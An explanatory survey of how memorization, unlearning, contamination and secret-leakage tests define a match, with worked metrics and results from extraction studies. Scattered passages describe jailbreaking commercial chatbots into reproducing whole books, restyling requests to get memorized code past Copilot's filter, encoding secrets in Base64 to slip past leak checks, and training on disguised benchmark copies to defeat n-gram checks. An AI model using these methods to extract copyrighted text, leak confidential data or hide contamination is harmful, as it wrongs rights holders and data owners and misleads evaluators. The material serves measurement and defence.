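# Verbatim and semantic matching in tests for memorization, unlearning, benchmark contamination and secret leakage

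## The four tests and what they count as a match

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a token). Models can reproduce some of that text. Whether a model can reproduce a given text matters for copyright, privacy, the reliability of exam-style scores, and the safety of confidential material that companies give their models. Researchers use four kinds of test to check for this. Each test compares two pieces of text, and two testers studying the same model can reach opposite conclusions because they use different methods of comparison.

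### Four questions about a text

A memorization test checks whether a model reproduces its training text. The tester gives the model the opening of a document and compares the model's continuation with the actual text. In *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage, and the scorer compares the next 100 tokens it generates with the original.

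Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material (the forget set) while keeping the rest of its knowledge. To test whether it worked, the tester asks the model questions about the forget set and about a retain set, which is a sample of the knowledge it should keep, and compares its answers with reference answers. A match counts as a failure on the forget set and a success on the retain set.

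A contamination test checks whether a model's training data included questions from a benchmark, which is a published set of questions with known answers. If it did, the model's score partly measures recall. The tester can search the training data for the questions or look for them in the model's output. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at the output in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. One model answered the programming problem it was given and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, including a typo ("examble") from the original.

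In a leakage test, the tester tries to get a working system to reveal a secret it has access to, such as a password or the system prompt (the hidden instructions its operator wrote). The tester then looks for the secret in the system's replies.

Each of these tests depends on a rule for what counts as "the same text". Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, includes the rule in the definition of memorization, which occurs when a function D, applied to the model's output and the true continuation, returns "true". Savine lists five candidates for D, ranging from a shared keyword to another language model's judgment. A rule is necessary even when all the training data is available. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that checking whether a text is in a dataset is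 easy only once someone has defined what counts as the same.

Tests can use a verbatim or a semantic criterion for a match. Under a verbatim criterion, two texts match only if they share the same characters, words or tokens, exactly or nearly so. Under a semantic criterion, they match if they have the same content, whatever the wording. The choice of criterion depends on the harm the tester is worried about. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, that copyright protects the expression of a fact but not the fact itself. A confidential salary, however, is leaked no matter how the model phrases it.

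Either kind of rule can err in two directions. A false positive is a match declared where there is none, and a false negative is a real match missed. In all four tests a false negative flatters the model or its developer, since the model appears to have memorized less, forgotten more, or kept its secret. (The retain set is the exception. There a missed match makes the model look as if it had lost something it still knows.)

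### The matching rules, from strict to loose

Exact match requires identical strings. Testers usually normalize the strings first, for example by ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, as Qin and colleagues do. Substring search is similar, but it looks for the reference anywhere inside a longer output.

N-gram overlap tests check for a shared run of n consecutive words or tokens. In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a text is a member of the dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. This is the same as exact match when n equals the length of the text, but if n is small, stock phrases can produce a match.

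Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 to 1, and the tester counts any score below a chosen limit as a match. This is the natural rule for near-verbatim copies, which differ from the original only by small edits.

BLEU comes from machine translation. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Then

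BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) contrasts it with edit distance: BLEU credits shared runs wherever they stand, so a reordered copy can still score high.

ROUGE-L drops the requirement that shared words be adjacent. Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed it for scoring machine-written summaries. Take a reference X of m words and an output Y of k words, and let LCS(X, Y) be the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, gaps allowed. Recall R, precision P and the combined score F are

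R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / k

F = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

With β = 1 this becomes F1 = 2 · LCS(X, Y) / (m + k). Lin notes that the summarization contests of the time used a β so large that only recall counted. Some unlearning papers, including *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), still report recall alone, so "ROUGE-L" in a results table can mean F1 or recall. In Savine's verbatim rule, LCS instead stands for the longest common sub*string*, which allows no gaps.

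Embedding similarity compares the meaning of texts rather than their wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The tester also has to choose a threshold for a match, which *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) sets by hand at 0.95 after inspecting samples at different thresholds. BERTScore falls between ROUGE-L and whole-text embeddings because it compares vectors for individual tokens in context. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) applies all three measures to the same outputs to check whether ROUGE-L had been too crude to detect a link between memorizing a text and labelling it accurately. The correlation stayed negative under all three, so a looser rule does not always change the conclusion. Some cosine measures still compare wording. One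 of Savine's five candidates takes the cosine of TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts weighted by rarity, so it misses a paraphrase that uses different words, as n-gram matching does.

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Attention Smoothing* reports the share of answers that such a model labels "entailment" when it compares them with the reference answers.

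Finally, an LLM judge is a language model that receives both texts and an instruction for comparing them. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) asks the judge for a yes or no on whether the output contains the same information as the reference. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) asks for a decimal score of the semantic distance between them. The instruction can also define a match broadly. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. This definition includes pairs that are not paraphrases.

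### One sentence, six outputs

Suppose the reference is the nine-word sentence "The vault code is kept in the red binder". The table gives string scores for six possible model outputs. The scores count whole words and ignore capitalization.

| Output | Longest shared run | Word edits | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 | Reveals the content? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copy | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
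| "The vault code is not kept in the red binder" | 5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | no, denies it |
| "The dog slept in the garden all afternoon" | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.35 | no |
| "You will find the combination for the safe in a crimson folder" | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.19 | yes |
| "Der Tresorcode wird im roten Ordner aufbewahrt" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base64 copy, beginning "VGhlIHZhdWx0" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | yes, once decoded |

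The paraphrase has twelve words, and its longest common subsequence with the reference is two words long ("the", then "in"). Its recall is therefore 2/9, its precision 2/12 and its F1 4/21, or about 0.19. The negated sentence contains all nine reference words in order plus one more, so its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 18/19, or about 0.95. *PSM* (2025), a method for protecting system prompts, counts ROUGE-L recall above 0.9 as a leak, so a reply that contradicted the prompt in this way would count as one.

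The sentence about the dog has nothing to do with vaults, yet it scores nearly twice as high as the paraphrase because of the matching words "the", "in" and "the". No ROUGE-L threshold sorts this table correctly. A threshold low enough to count the paraphrase as a match also counts the dog sentence and the negation, and it still excludes the German sentence. Edit distance has the same problem. A raw ROUGE-L score therefore means little without a comparison. In *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, the evidence against verbatim memorization is that the scores stay at baseline level, not that they are zero.

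The ordering from strict to loose is only approximate. The negation is a single edit away from the reference, but its BLEU score is below the 0.75 threshold that *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* adopts from earlier work. Two word pairs, three triples and four runs of four contain the inserted word and so don't match the reference, and these are a large share of the sequences in a ten-word sentence. The same insertion in the middle of a 50-token passage would leave BLEU at about 0.95. The n-gram result also depends on n, since the negation matches at n = 5 but not at n = 6.

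The same errors occur in real evaluations. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a question about a goalkeeper's sport, to which the model answers "soccer" and the reference answer is "association football". Exact match and ROUGE-L both give the model's answer a score of zero. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) shows the opposite error, in which answers that share the reference's structure but state a wrong fact get high ROUGE scores.

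String rules also produce false positives when no negation is involved. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show two unrelated algebra questions that count as a match under n-gram overlap because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Qin and colleagues found a subtler case in WinoGrande, a benchmark built from twin sentences that differ in one word. A model that has just read one twin can write the other without having seen it. All four models they examined produced matches for between 12.6% and 14.4% of that test set, including two models with almost no matches elsewhere, so Qin and colleagues do not count those matches as evidence.

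On the vault sentence, the main benefit of an entailment model is that it should reject the negation. Its result on the paraphrase is less certain, because a folder is not strictly a binder and a model that applies the distinction could answer "neither". A judge model can handle the German version. These scorers also make mistakes, so a tester has to measure their errors before relying on the verdicts.

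### Paraphrase, translation and reversible encoding

The last three rows of the table hide the content in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

A paraphrase changes the words but stays in the same language. It can also make the content less precise, as "crimson folder" does, so someone has to decide how much precision can be lost before the content no longer counts as the same. No mechanical procedure can recover the original wording from a paraphrase.

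A translation replaces nearly every word, though names and numbers often survive. Semantic scorers can miss it too. Yang and colleagues point out that most embedding models give different vectors to the same sentence in two languages, and that only models trained on several languages catch a translated copy. The problem can also arise when no one is trying to evade a test. According to *Uncovering the Potential Risks*, multilingual models that went through unlearning in English only may start answering in the wrong language, and scores based on a reference answer then don't accurately measure what the model still knows.

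Reversible encodings such as Base64, which rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 symbols, keep every character recoverable. Hartmann and colleagues mention a simpler example, an instruction to replace every "a" with "4" and every "o" with "0", which has been enough to get text past content filters. A tester can detect such copies without a model of meaning by decoding the text before comparing strings. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a scanner for the software tools that AI agents call, does this. Plain substring matching missed copies encoded in hex, Base64 or ROT13, but adding decoded versions of the output allowed the scanner to detect them. The method covers only the encodings someone thought to include. It does not cover encrypted, compressed or reworded leaks, so although a match is evidence of a leak, finding no match does little to rule one out.

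### Why strings became the default

The first reason is the amount of computation, at least for searching training data. For M training items and N test items, Yang and colleagues put n-gram overlap at O(MN) operations and embedding search at O(MN + M + N). These are nearly equal, but the extra M + N operations are runs of a neural network, and M is enormous. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, rules out embeddings for this reason at the scale of trillions of tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100s, high-end AI chips, to embed 260 gigabytes, which covered all of the model Olmo 3's later-stage training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining text.

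*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) searches each reply for the secret as a substring, ignoring case. The paper uses this method because the same input always gets the same score, the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and scoring a reply takes milliseconds, which matters over more than 20,000 evaluations. It also deliberately favors false negatives over false positives. That choice is defensible, but it means that a reply consisting only of the secret in Base64 scores zero.

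Exact matches are also more convincing evidence than semantic ones. A long exact copy is hard to explain by chance, and anyone can check it by eye. A cosine similarity of 0.93 is convincing only to readers who trust the embedding model.

### Comparing an output, searching a corpus

Most memorization, unlearning and leakage tests compare a model's output with a reference, while developers looking for benchmark questions before training compare test items with the training corpus. An LLM judge is practical for the first kind of matching, which needs one comparison per reply, but the second requires checking every document against every question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes an index of hashed n-grams for searching the corpus and says that it will not find a paraphrased or translated question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a compromise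 for its much smaller post-training data, in which similarity signals that take little compute select a shortlist of pairs and a judge reads only those.

A false positive in a corpus search removes a harmless training document, which hardly matters in a large corpus. A false positive on a model's output is more serious because it can lead to a public accusation that the developer trained on the benchmark or on someone's book. A corpus search also requires access to the corpus, which outsiders seldom have.

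To show that a model has output memorized training text, a tester must match the output to a reference and then match that reference to the training data. One match can succeed when the other fails. For example, Liu and colleagues trained models to complete a passage word for word even though no training document shared an n-gram with it.

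## Measuring how much training text a model reproduces

In the standard memorization test, called discoverable extraction, the tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and lets it generate 50 more. The passage counts as extracted only if the generated tokens are identical to the passage's last 50 (the suffix). The tester repeats this over thousands of passages and calculates the extraction rate, which is the percentage extracted. Developers often publish this rate when they release a model.

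The rate depends heavily on the test setup. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports four rates for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The rates range from 0.61% to 2.57%.

### Choosing the passages and their length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues introduced the exact 50-token test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on an 800-gigabyte collection of text and code called the Pile. Testing the whole collection would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew samples of about 50,000 passages. They chose a 50-token suffix because 50 tokens in the Pile average 127 characters, well over the length of a typical English sentence.

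A shorter suffix would produce more matches, but many of them would be text the model could predict without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with passages from entries dated after that data ended. With a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have seen. With a 50-token suffix, it completed 0.74% and 0.04%. Predictability therefore explains about a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens and about 5% at 50. However, with the longer suffix, the test can't detect a memorized phone number unless the model also reproduces the text around it.

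The measured rate also depends on the length of the prefix. In one of Carlini and colleagues' samples, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. The longer prefix reveals more of what the model has stored, but few outsiders could supply 450 tokens of the exact original. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) instead varies the context, measuring the probability of the suffix after the prefix alone and again with surrounding context.

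Those percentages are also high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the Pile, and models memorize repeated text more often. In a random sample, the same model completed only 7% of passages, even with a 950-token prefix. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. Two extraction rates are therefore comparable only if the testers sampled passages in the same way.

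Finally, a test can compare the output with only the true suffix or with all the training data. The usual test checks only the true suffix, so it can miss other genuine continuations when a prefix occurs in many documents. For passages that occur 100 times in the Pile, 15.8% of outputs matched the true suffix, while 32.6% matched text somewhere in the training data. Carlini and colleagues used the narrower test for their main results because searching the whole training set takes so much computation.

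### One greedy attempt or many samples

Most published rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This needs only one output per passage, and the same prompt always gives the same result. Commercial systems usually sample instead, picking the next token at random according to its probability. A user who repeats a request gets different replies, and one of them may copy training text that greedy decoding would have missed.

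*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where greedy decoding fails to reproduce a suffix from the training text. The first 36 tokens of the true suffix were each the model's most probable next token, but the 37th was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding picked the most probable token there and never returned to the original text. With sampling, the model produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

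They propose to report this probability instead of a yes or no. Let p_z be the chance that one attempt produces the exact suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given the text before it, and a tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate it in a single pass without generating anything. The chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)^n, so reaching a chance of p takes

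n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

attempts. With p_z = 0.162, four attempts give slightly better than even odds and 17 give 95%.

Greedy decoding can greatly understate how much text a model can reproduce. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B (another open model trained on the Pile) had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3%. With no limit on the number of sampled attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what users will see. If a passage counts only when there is at least a 99.9% chance that one of the attempts reproduces it, the same model needs more than 169 attempts per passage to match its greedy rate. The choice of method can also change which model has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under repeated sampling.

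The number of attempts to allow depends on the harm. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success in a thousand tries may be enough. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no fixed threshold. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if p_z is at least 0.1%, which by the formula above means about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of a copy. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token suffix reaches 0.1% only if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.87. Counting every passage with a probability above zero would be too loose, because it would include text the model could produce without having memorized it.

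### Copies with small changes

More attempts don't help an exact-match test find a copy if the model reliably leaves out one comma. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed how much an exact-match rule can miss, using a filter that enforced the rule perfectly.

Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of 10 tokens from the training data. If it would, the filter blocks the token and the model picks another. Searching 800 gigabytes at every step would be too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues stored the 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item it holds but occasionally reports one it doesn't. Such an error only blocks a harmless phrase. A Bloom filter for every 10-gram in the Pile would take up 40.5 gigabytes.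 The experiments used a 1.6-gigabyte filter that held only 10-grams occurring at least ten times, since models seldom memorize rare ones.

The models' output became less similar to the training text, but some of it was still recognizably copied. Models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", then continued copying the original. GitHub Copilot, a commercial code assistant, had its own exact-match filter at the time, but Ippolito and colleagues got memorized code past it by changing the style of the request, and sometimes without changing the request at all.

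A model can pass a 10-gram filter by changing one token in every ten, which is five changes in a 50-token suffix. The result is 90% identical to the original, but an exact-match test counts it as not reproduced. Its token-level BLEU score is about 0.76.

That is just enough to count as a copy under the looser rule that Ippolito and colleagues then tried. They repeated Carlini and colleagues' experiment with no filter in place and counted an output as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. Measured memorization rose by up to a factor of two. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples and warn that the rule may both overcount and undercount. They doubt a human judge would call every match a copy, and note that a filter based on this rule could block a lot of harmless text. The rule can undercount because a sixth scattered change to the example above lowers BLEU to about 0.71, so the passage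 is missed even though 44 of its 50 tokens are still in place.

Later work often uses edit distance, which is easier to interpret. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models*, the developers of Google's Gemini 2.5 treat a sample as approximately memorized if the edit distance is less than a tenth of the text's length. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* allows up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix and also applies the 0.1% probability threshold.

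Calculating that probability is difficult because there are so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper instead uses beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five edits of the original. This costs about as much as 20 samples, and the sum can only be too low, since it leaves out any variant that dropped out of the search. These are the four results for OLMo 2 32B:

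| Match rule | One greedy attempt | At least a 0.1% chance per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Each relaxation of the matching rule raises the rate by a factor of roughly two or more, and together they quadruple it. Rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff, so the looser rules were not just matching predictable prose.

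For some texts, the exact rule fails because of trivial differences. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the 0.1% threshold for Llama 2 70B only when the test allowed small edits, and for 80% of these the chance of an exact copy was zero. In one example, the only difference was a space next to a dash, and the near-verbatim versions had a combined probability of 78%. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from several editions of the book. Comparing output with a single edition can therefore produce mismatches unrelated to how well the model has memorized the text.

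### Extracting whole books from commercial models

The 50/50 test is poorly suited to commercial chatbots. Developers train these models to answer requests, so they don't reliably continue a fragment of text. Their interfaces usually hide the probabilities. A 50-token match is also weak evidence of how much of a book someone could obtain. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test for four such models.

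They gave each model the beginning of a short opening passage, typically the book's first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of that passage, they kept asking for more until the model refused or marked the end of the book, or until they reached the request limit. They then joined the replies and compared them with the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the first request, so for them they used a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one.

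The score is near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long matching blocks and in the right order. A program first finds the runs of words that the two texts share. It then cleans up these runs in two passes:

1. It joins neighboring runs separated by at most two words in each text, and discards any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
2. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words.

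In both passes the gap must be about the same length in the book and in the output. If m is the number of matching words left at the end and |B| is the length of the book in words, then

nv-recall = m / |B|

Suppose a model's output matches a 1,000-word text for 70 words, changes one word, matches for 40, changes eight, and matches for 30. Much later it matches for another 15. The first pass joins the 70-word and 40-word matches into a block of 110 matching words and discards the 15-word match. The second pass joins the 30-word match to that block, which then has 140 matching words, not counting the nine changed ones. The nv-recall is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%.

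The rule is so strict that a model could reproduce 79% of the book word for word and score zero. This would happen if it repeatedly copied 15 words and changed the next four, because the first pass would discard every run. The score also leaves out passages in the wrong order and counts a repeated passage only once. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these omissions to avoid counting chance resemblances as copying.

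For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were as follows:

| Model | nv-recall | Jailbreak | Longest block (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but in most of the other experiments the model reproduced 10% or less of the book. These percentages are probably higher than they would be for books in general, since Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700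 words.

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, and they rule out using the results in the table to rank models by how much each has memorized. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of settings on this same Harry Potter book and kept the best. GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects a refusal, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter. They extracted more from it when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can restore recall of books that a model otherwise declines to reproduce.

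The results are also old for this field. Ahmed and colleagues ran the tests in August and September 2025, and by the end of November Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. No comparable book test of a model released in 2026 seems to have been published. Cooper and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still used Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The figures show that commercial safeguards failed to prevent book-length copying in mid-2025, but they don't show how the models on sale at the end of 2026 would behave.

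### What nv-recall leaves out

Like other string rules, nv-recall does not count summaries, translations or thorough paraphrases. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote a version of the opening scene with the same character facing the same pale figures in the woods. Ahmed and colleagues saw borrowed plots and names in the output of all four models but did not try to measure this borrowing.

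This strictness makes sense because Ahmed and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data and had to show from the output alone that the book was in it. A model trained only on reviews of a novel could still summarize it faithfully, and two writers can describe the same scene in similar words. Neither explanation is plausible for a passage that follows a novel almost word for word for hundreds of words. The study's 100-word minimum is well above the 50-token standard, which is about 38 words of ordinary prose. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues ran the procedure on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model got past the first stage.

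The same strictness makes nv-recall a poor measure for other purposes. A model that revealed a patient's name and diagnosis would score zero, since these take up far fewer than 100 words. Nv-recall also doesn't show whether an output infringes copyright. The US legal test is substantial similarity, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, and courts can find it in text that is not a near-verbatim copy.

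## Deciding whether reproduced text was memorized

An exact copy shows that a model can produce a text. Testers usually also want to conclude that the text was in the training data and that the model memorized it, meaning that training made the model assign an unusually high probability to that particular text. A copy supports these conclusions only if nothing else explains the copy. A model can also reproduce a text because it is easy to predict, because it is already in the prompt, or because the model can piece it together from similar passages.

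### Copies that don't depend on memory

In the simplest case, a model reproduces text it has not memorized because the prompt contains that text. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data, and it repeated 70.1% of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 entries that postdate the training data. Someone who tested only the first group could have mistaken this copying for memorization and reported an extraction rate of 70%.

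In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that produces it and is shorter than the text itself. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this rule to Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of the remark's own words. Since the model could not have memorized Brunson's remark, passing this test doesn't show that it memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

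A text can also be predictable from its own beginning. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier studied passages from the Pile for which Pythia models, given a 32-token prefix, reproduce the 32-token suffix exactly. They label a passage "Guess" if the suffix repeats a pattern in the prefix or continues it by counting up, or if the two halves overlap heavily (a score of at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L or on ROUGE-3, which counts shared trigrams). They label every other completed passage "Recall". One guessed passage, a list of drawing commands in which only the numbers change from line to line, had two copies in the training data. A recalled passage, from a news commentary on a plane crash, had 783.

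Dentan and colleagues chose these categories because they correspond to a difference inside the model. They trained small classifiers on the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages with an F1 score of at least 89.0% for every category. With an older four-category scheme, the lowest score was only 64.7%. Guessing depended mostly on the model's lower layers and recall on its highest ones. This evidence comes from a single family of models. The labelling rule compares the suffix only with the prefix, so it can miss text that is predictable for another reason, such as a list of facts the model has seen in many different forms.

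### Completing text after its removal from the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model had to be trained on a text to reproduce it is to remove the text and train the model again. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-2-style models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data and trained a new model from scratch.

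The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Stricter filters lowered this figure by deleting any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter n-gram with one of the sequences. With n = 5, it fell to about 1%.

Near-duplicates left in the training data explain much of this. One surviving sequence was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The exact filter had deleted one version but missed pages that printed the amendment without a comma or with a lower-case "state". Other surviving sequences were standard sentences from websites that fill in a new title or surname on each page. Liu and colleagues picked six surviving sequences at random, two for each of three filters, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of all six. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar mix of completed texts for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2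 model, including many licenses and other boilerplate.

The few sequences that passed the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues also tested the remaining sequences on models trained on other data. Those models could complete a larger share of them as the filter got stricter, which suggests that the remaining text was predictable. The 25-token suffix, half the usual length, probably let in more predictable text.

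These results show a problem with defining membership by n-gram overlap. With n = 50, the Sixth Amendment counts as a non-member of a dataset that contains it in slightly different form. With n = 5, the definition catches most such cases but also matches a lot of unrelated text, and the filter deleted about 31% of training tokens, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. No value in between avoids both errors. The results also imply a limit on unlearning, because even a model retrained without the forget set, which researchers usually treat as the ideal outcome, could still reproduce some of the text.

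### Learning a text from altered copies

Liu and colleagues then tried to exploit the definition. They took three texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. From each text they created up to 2,000 altered copies that shared no n-gram with the original for the chosen n, and they fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies alone. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's completion was more than 90% similar to the original by edit distance.

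They altered the texts in three ways:

- They cut the text into overlapping chunks and surrounded each chunk with random tokens. This mostly failed with 25-token chunks, and only some models succeeded with 100-token chunks.
- They replaced tokens at different positions in each copy with random ones. Even the smallest model reproduced its target word for word when half of the tokens in every copy were random.
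- They switched letters at random between upper and lower case. A person can still read "THIS Is A stRing", but the model receives entirely different tokens. This generally worked.

Larger models succeeded more often. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on a disguised version of a benchmark and truthfully report that the training data had no n-gram overlap with the original.

Liu and colleagues argue that the definition ignores information that went into producing the data, and they don't think a better measure of distance would fix this. Making the altered copies required the whole original, so the original shaped the training set even though it isn't in it. They could not produce the same effect with natural data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models often reproduce long passages without having seen something very close to them, though it is good evidence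 that someone can evade an n-gram check.

Cooper and colleagues object that the study never removed near-duplicates from what it called non-members, so that many of the surprising completions are ordinary memorization. Their own definition has a tolerance, ε. A text s is a member if the training data contains any text y of the same length for which

d(y, s) ≤ ε

where d is a measure of difference such as token edit distance. With ε = 0, only exact copies count. With ε = 5, a 50-token text is a member if some training text is within five edits of it. To be a non-member, a text must have no such neighbor anywhere in the data, which is a stronger condition than being absent itself.

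With the tolerance, the Sixth Amendment counts as a member, because a missing comma and a lower-case letter amount to far fewer than five edits. The tolerance is too small for the deliberately altered copies. If half the tokens are random, every 50-token stretch is about 25 edits from the original, so the original is still a non-member at ε = 5. A tolerance of 25 would include it, but would also count texts that share only a template as members. The two groups disagree less about the natural cases than their titles suggest, since Liu and colleagues also attribute the survivors to near-duplicates and simple patterns.

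### Setting a threshold with text the model has not seen

Cooper and colleagues mainly propose asking whether the model reproduces a suspected text more readily than comparable text from outside its training data, instead of asking whether a copy alone proves memorization. The suspected texts are the candidates, and the comparison texts, which must be non-members, are the controls. The test uses the same model, kind of prompt and scoring rule for both, and gives each text a score, such as the probability of an exact copy.

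Suppose there are N controls. The conformal p-value of a candidate s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses α, the highest acceptable false positive rate. If p(s) is no greater than α, the tester claims that the model memorized s. Equivalently, the tester can use the K-th highest control score as a threshold, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number. The tester then claims memorization for any candidate that scores strictly higher than the threshold.

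With 999 controls and a false positive rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the 10th-highest control score. Suppose that score is 0.002. A candidate that scores 0.004, with six controls at or above it, has a p-value of 7/1,000 = 0.007 and passes. A candidate that scores exactly 0.002 has ten controls at or above it, so its p-value is 11/1,000 = 0.011 and it fails.

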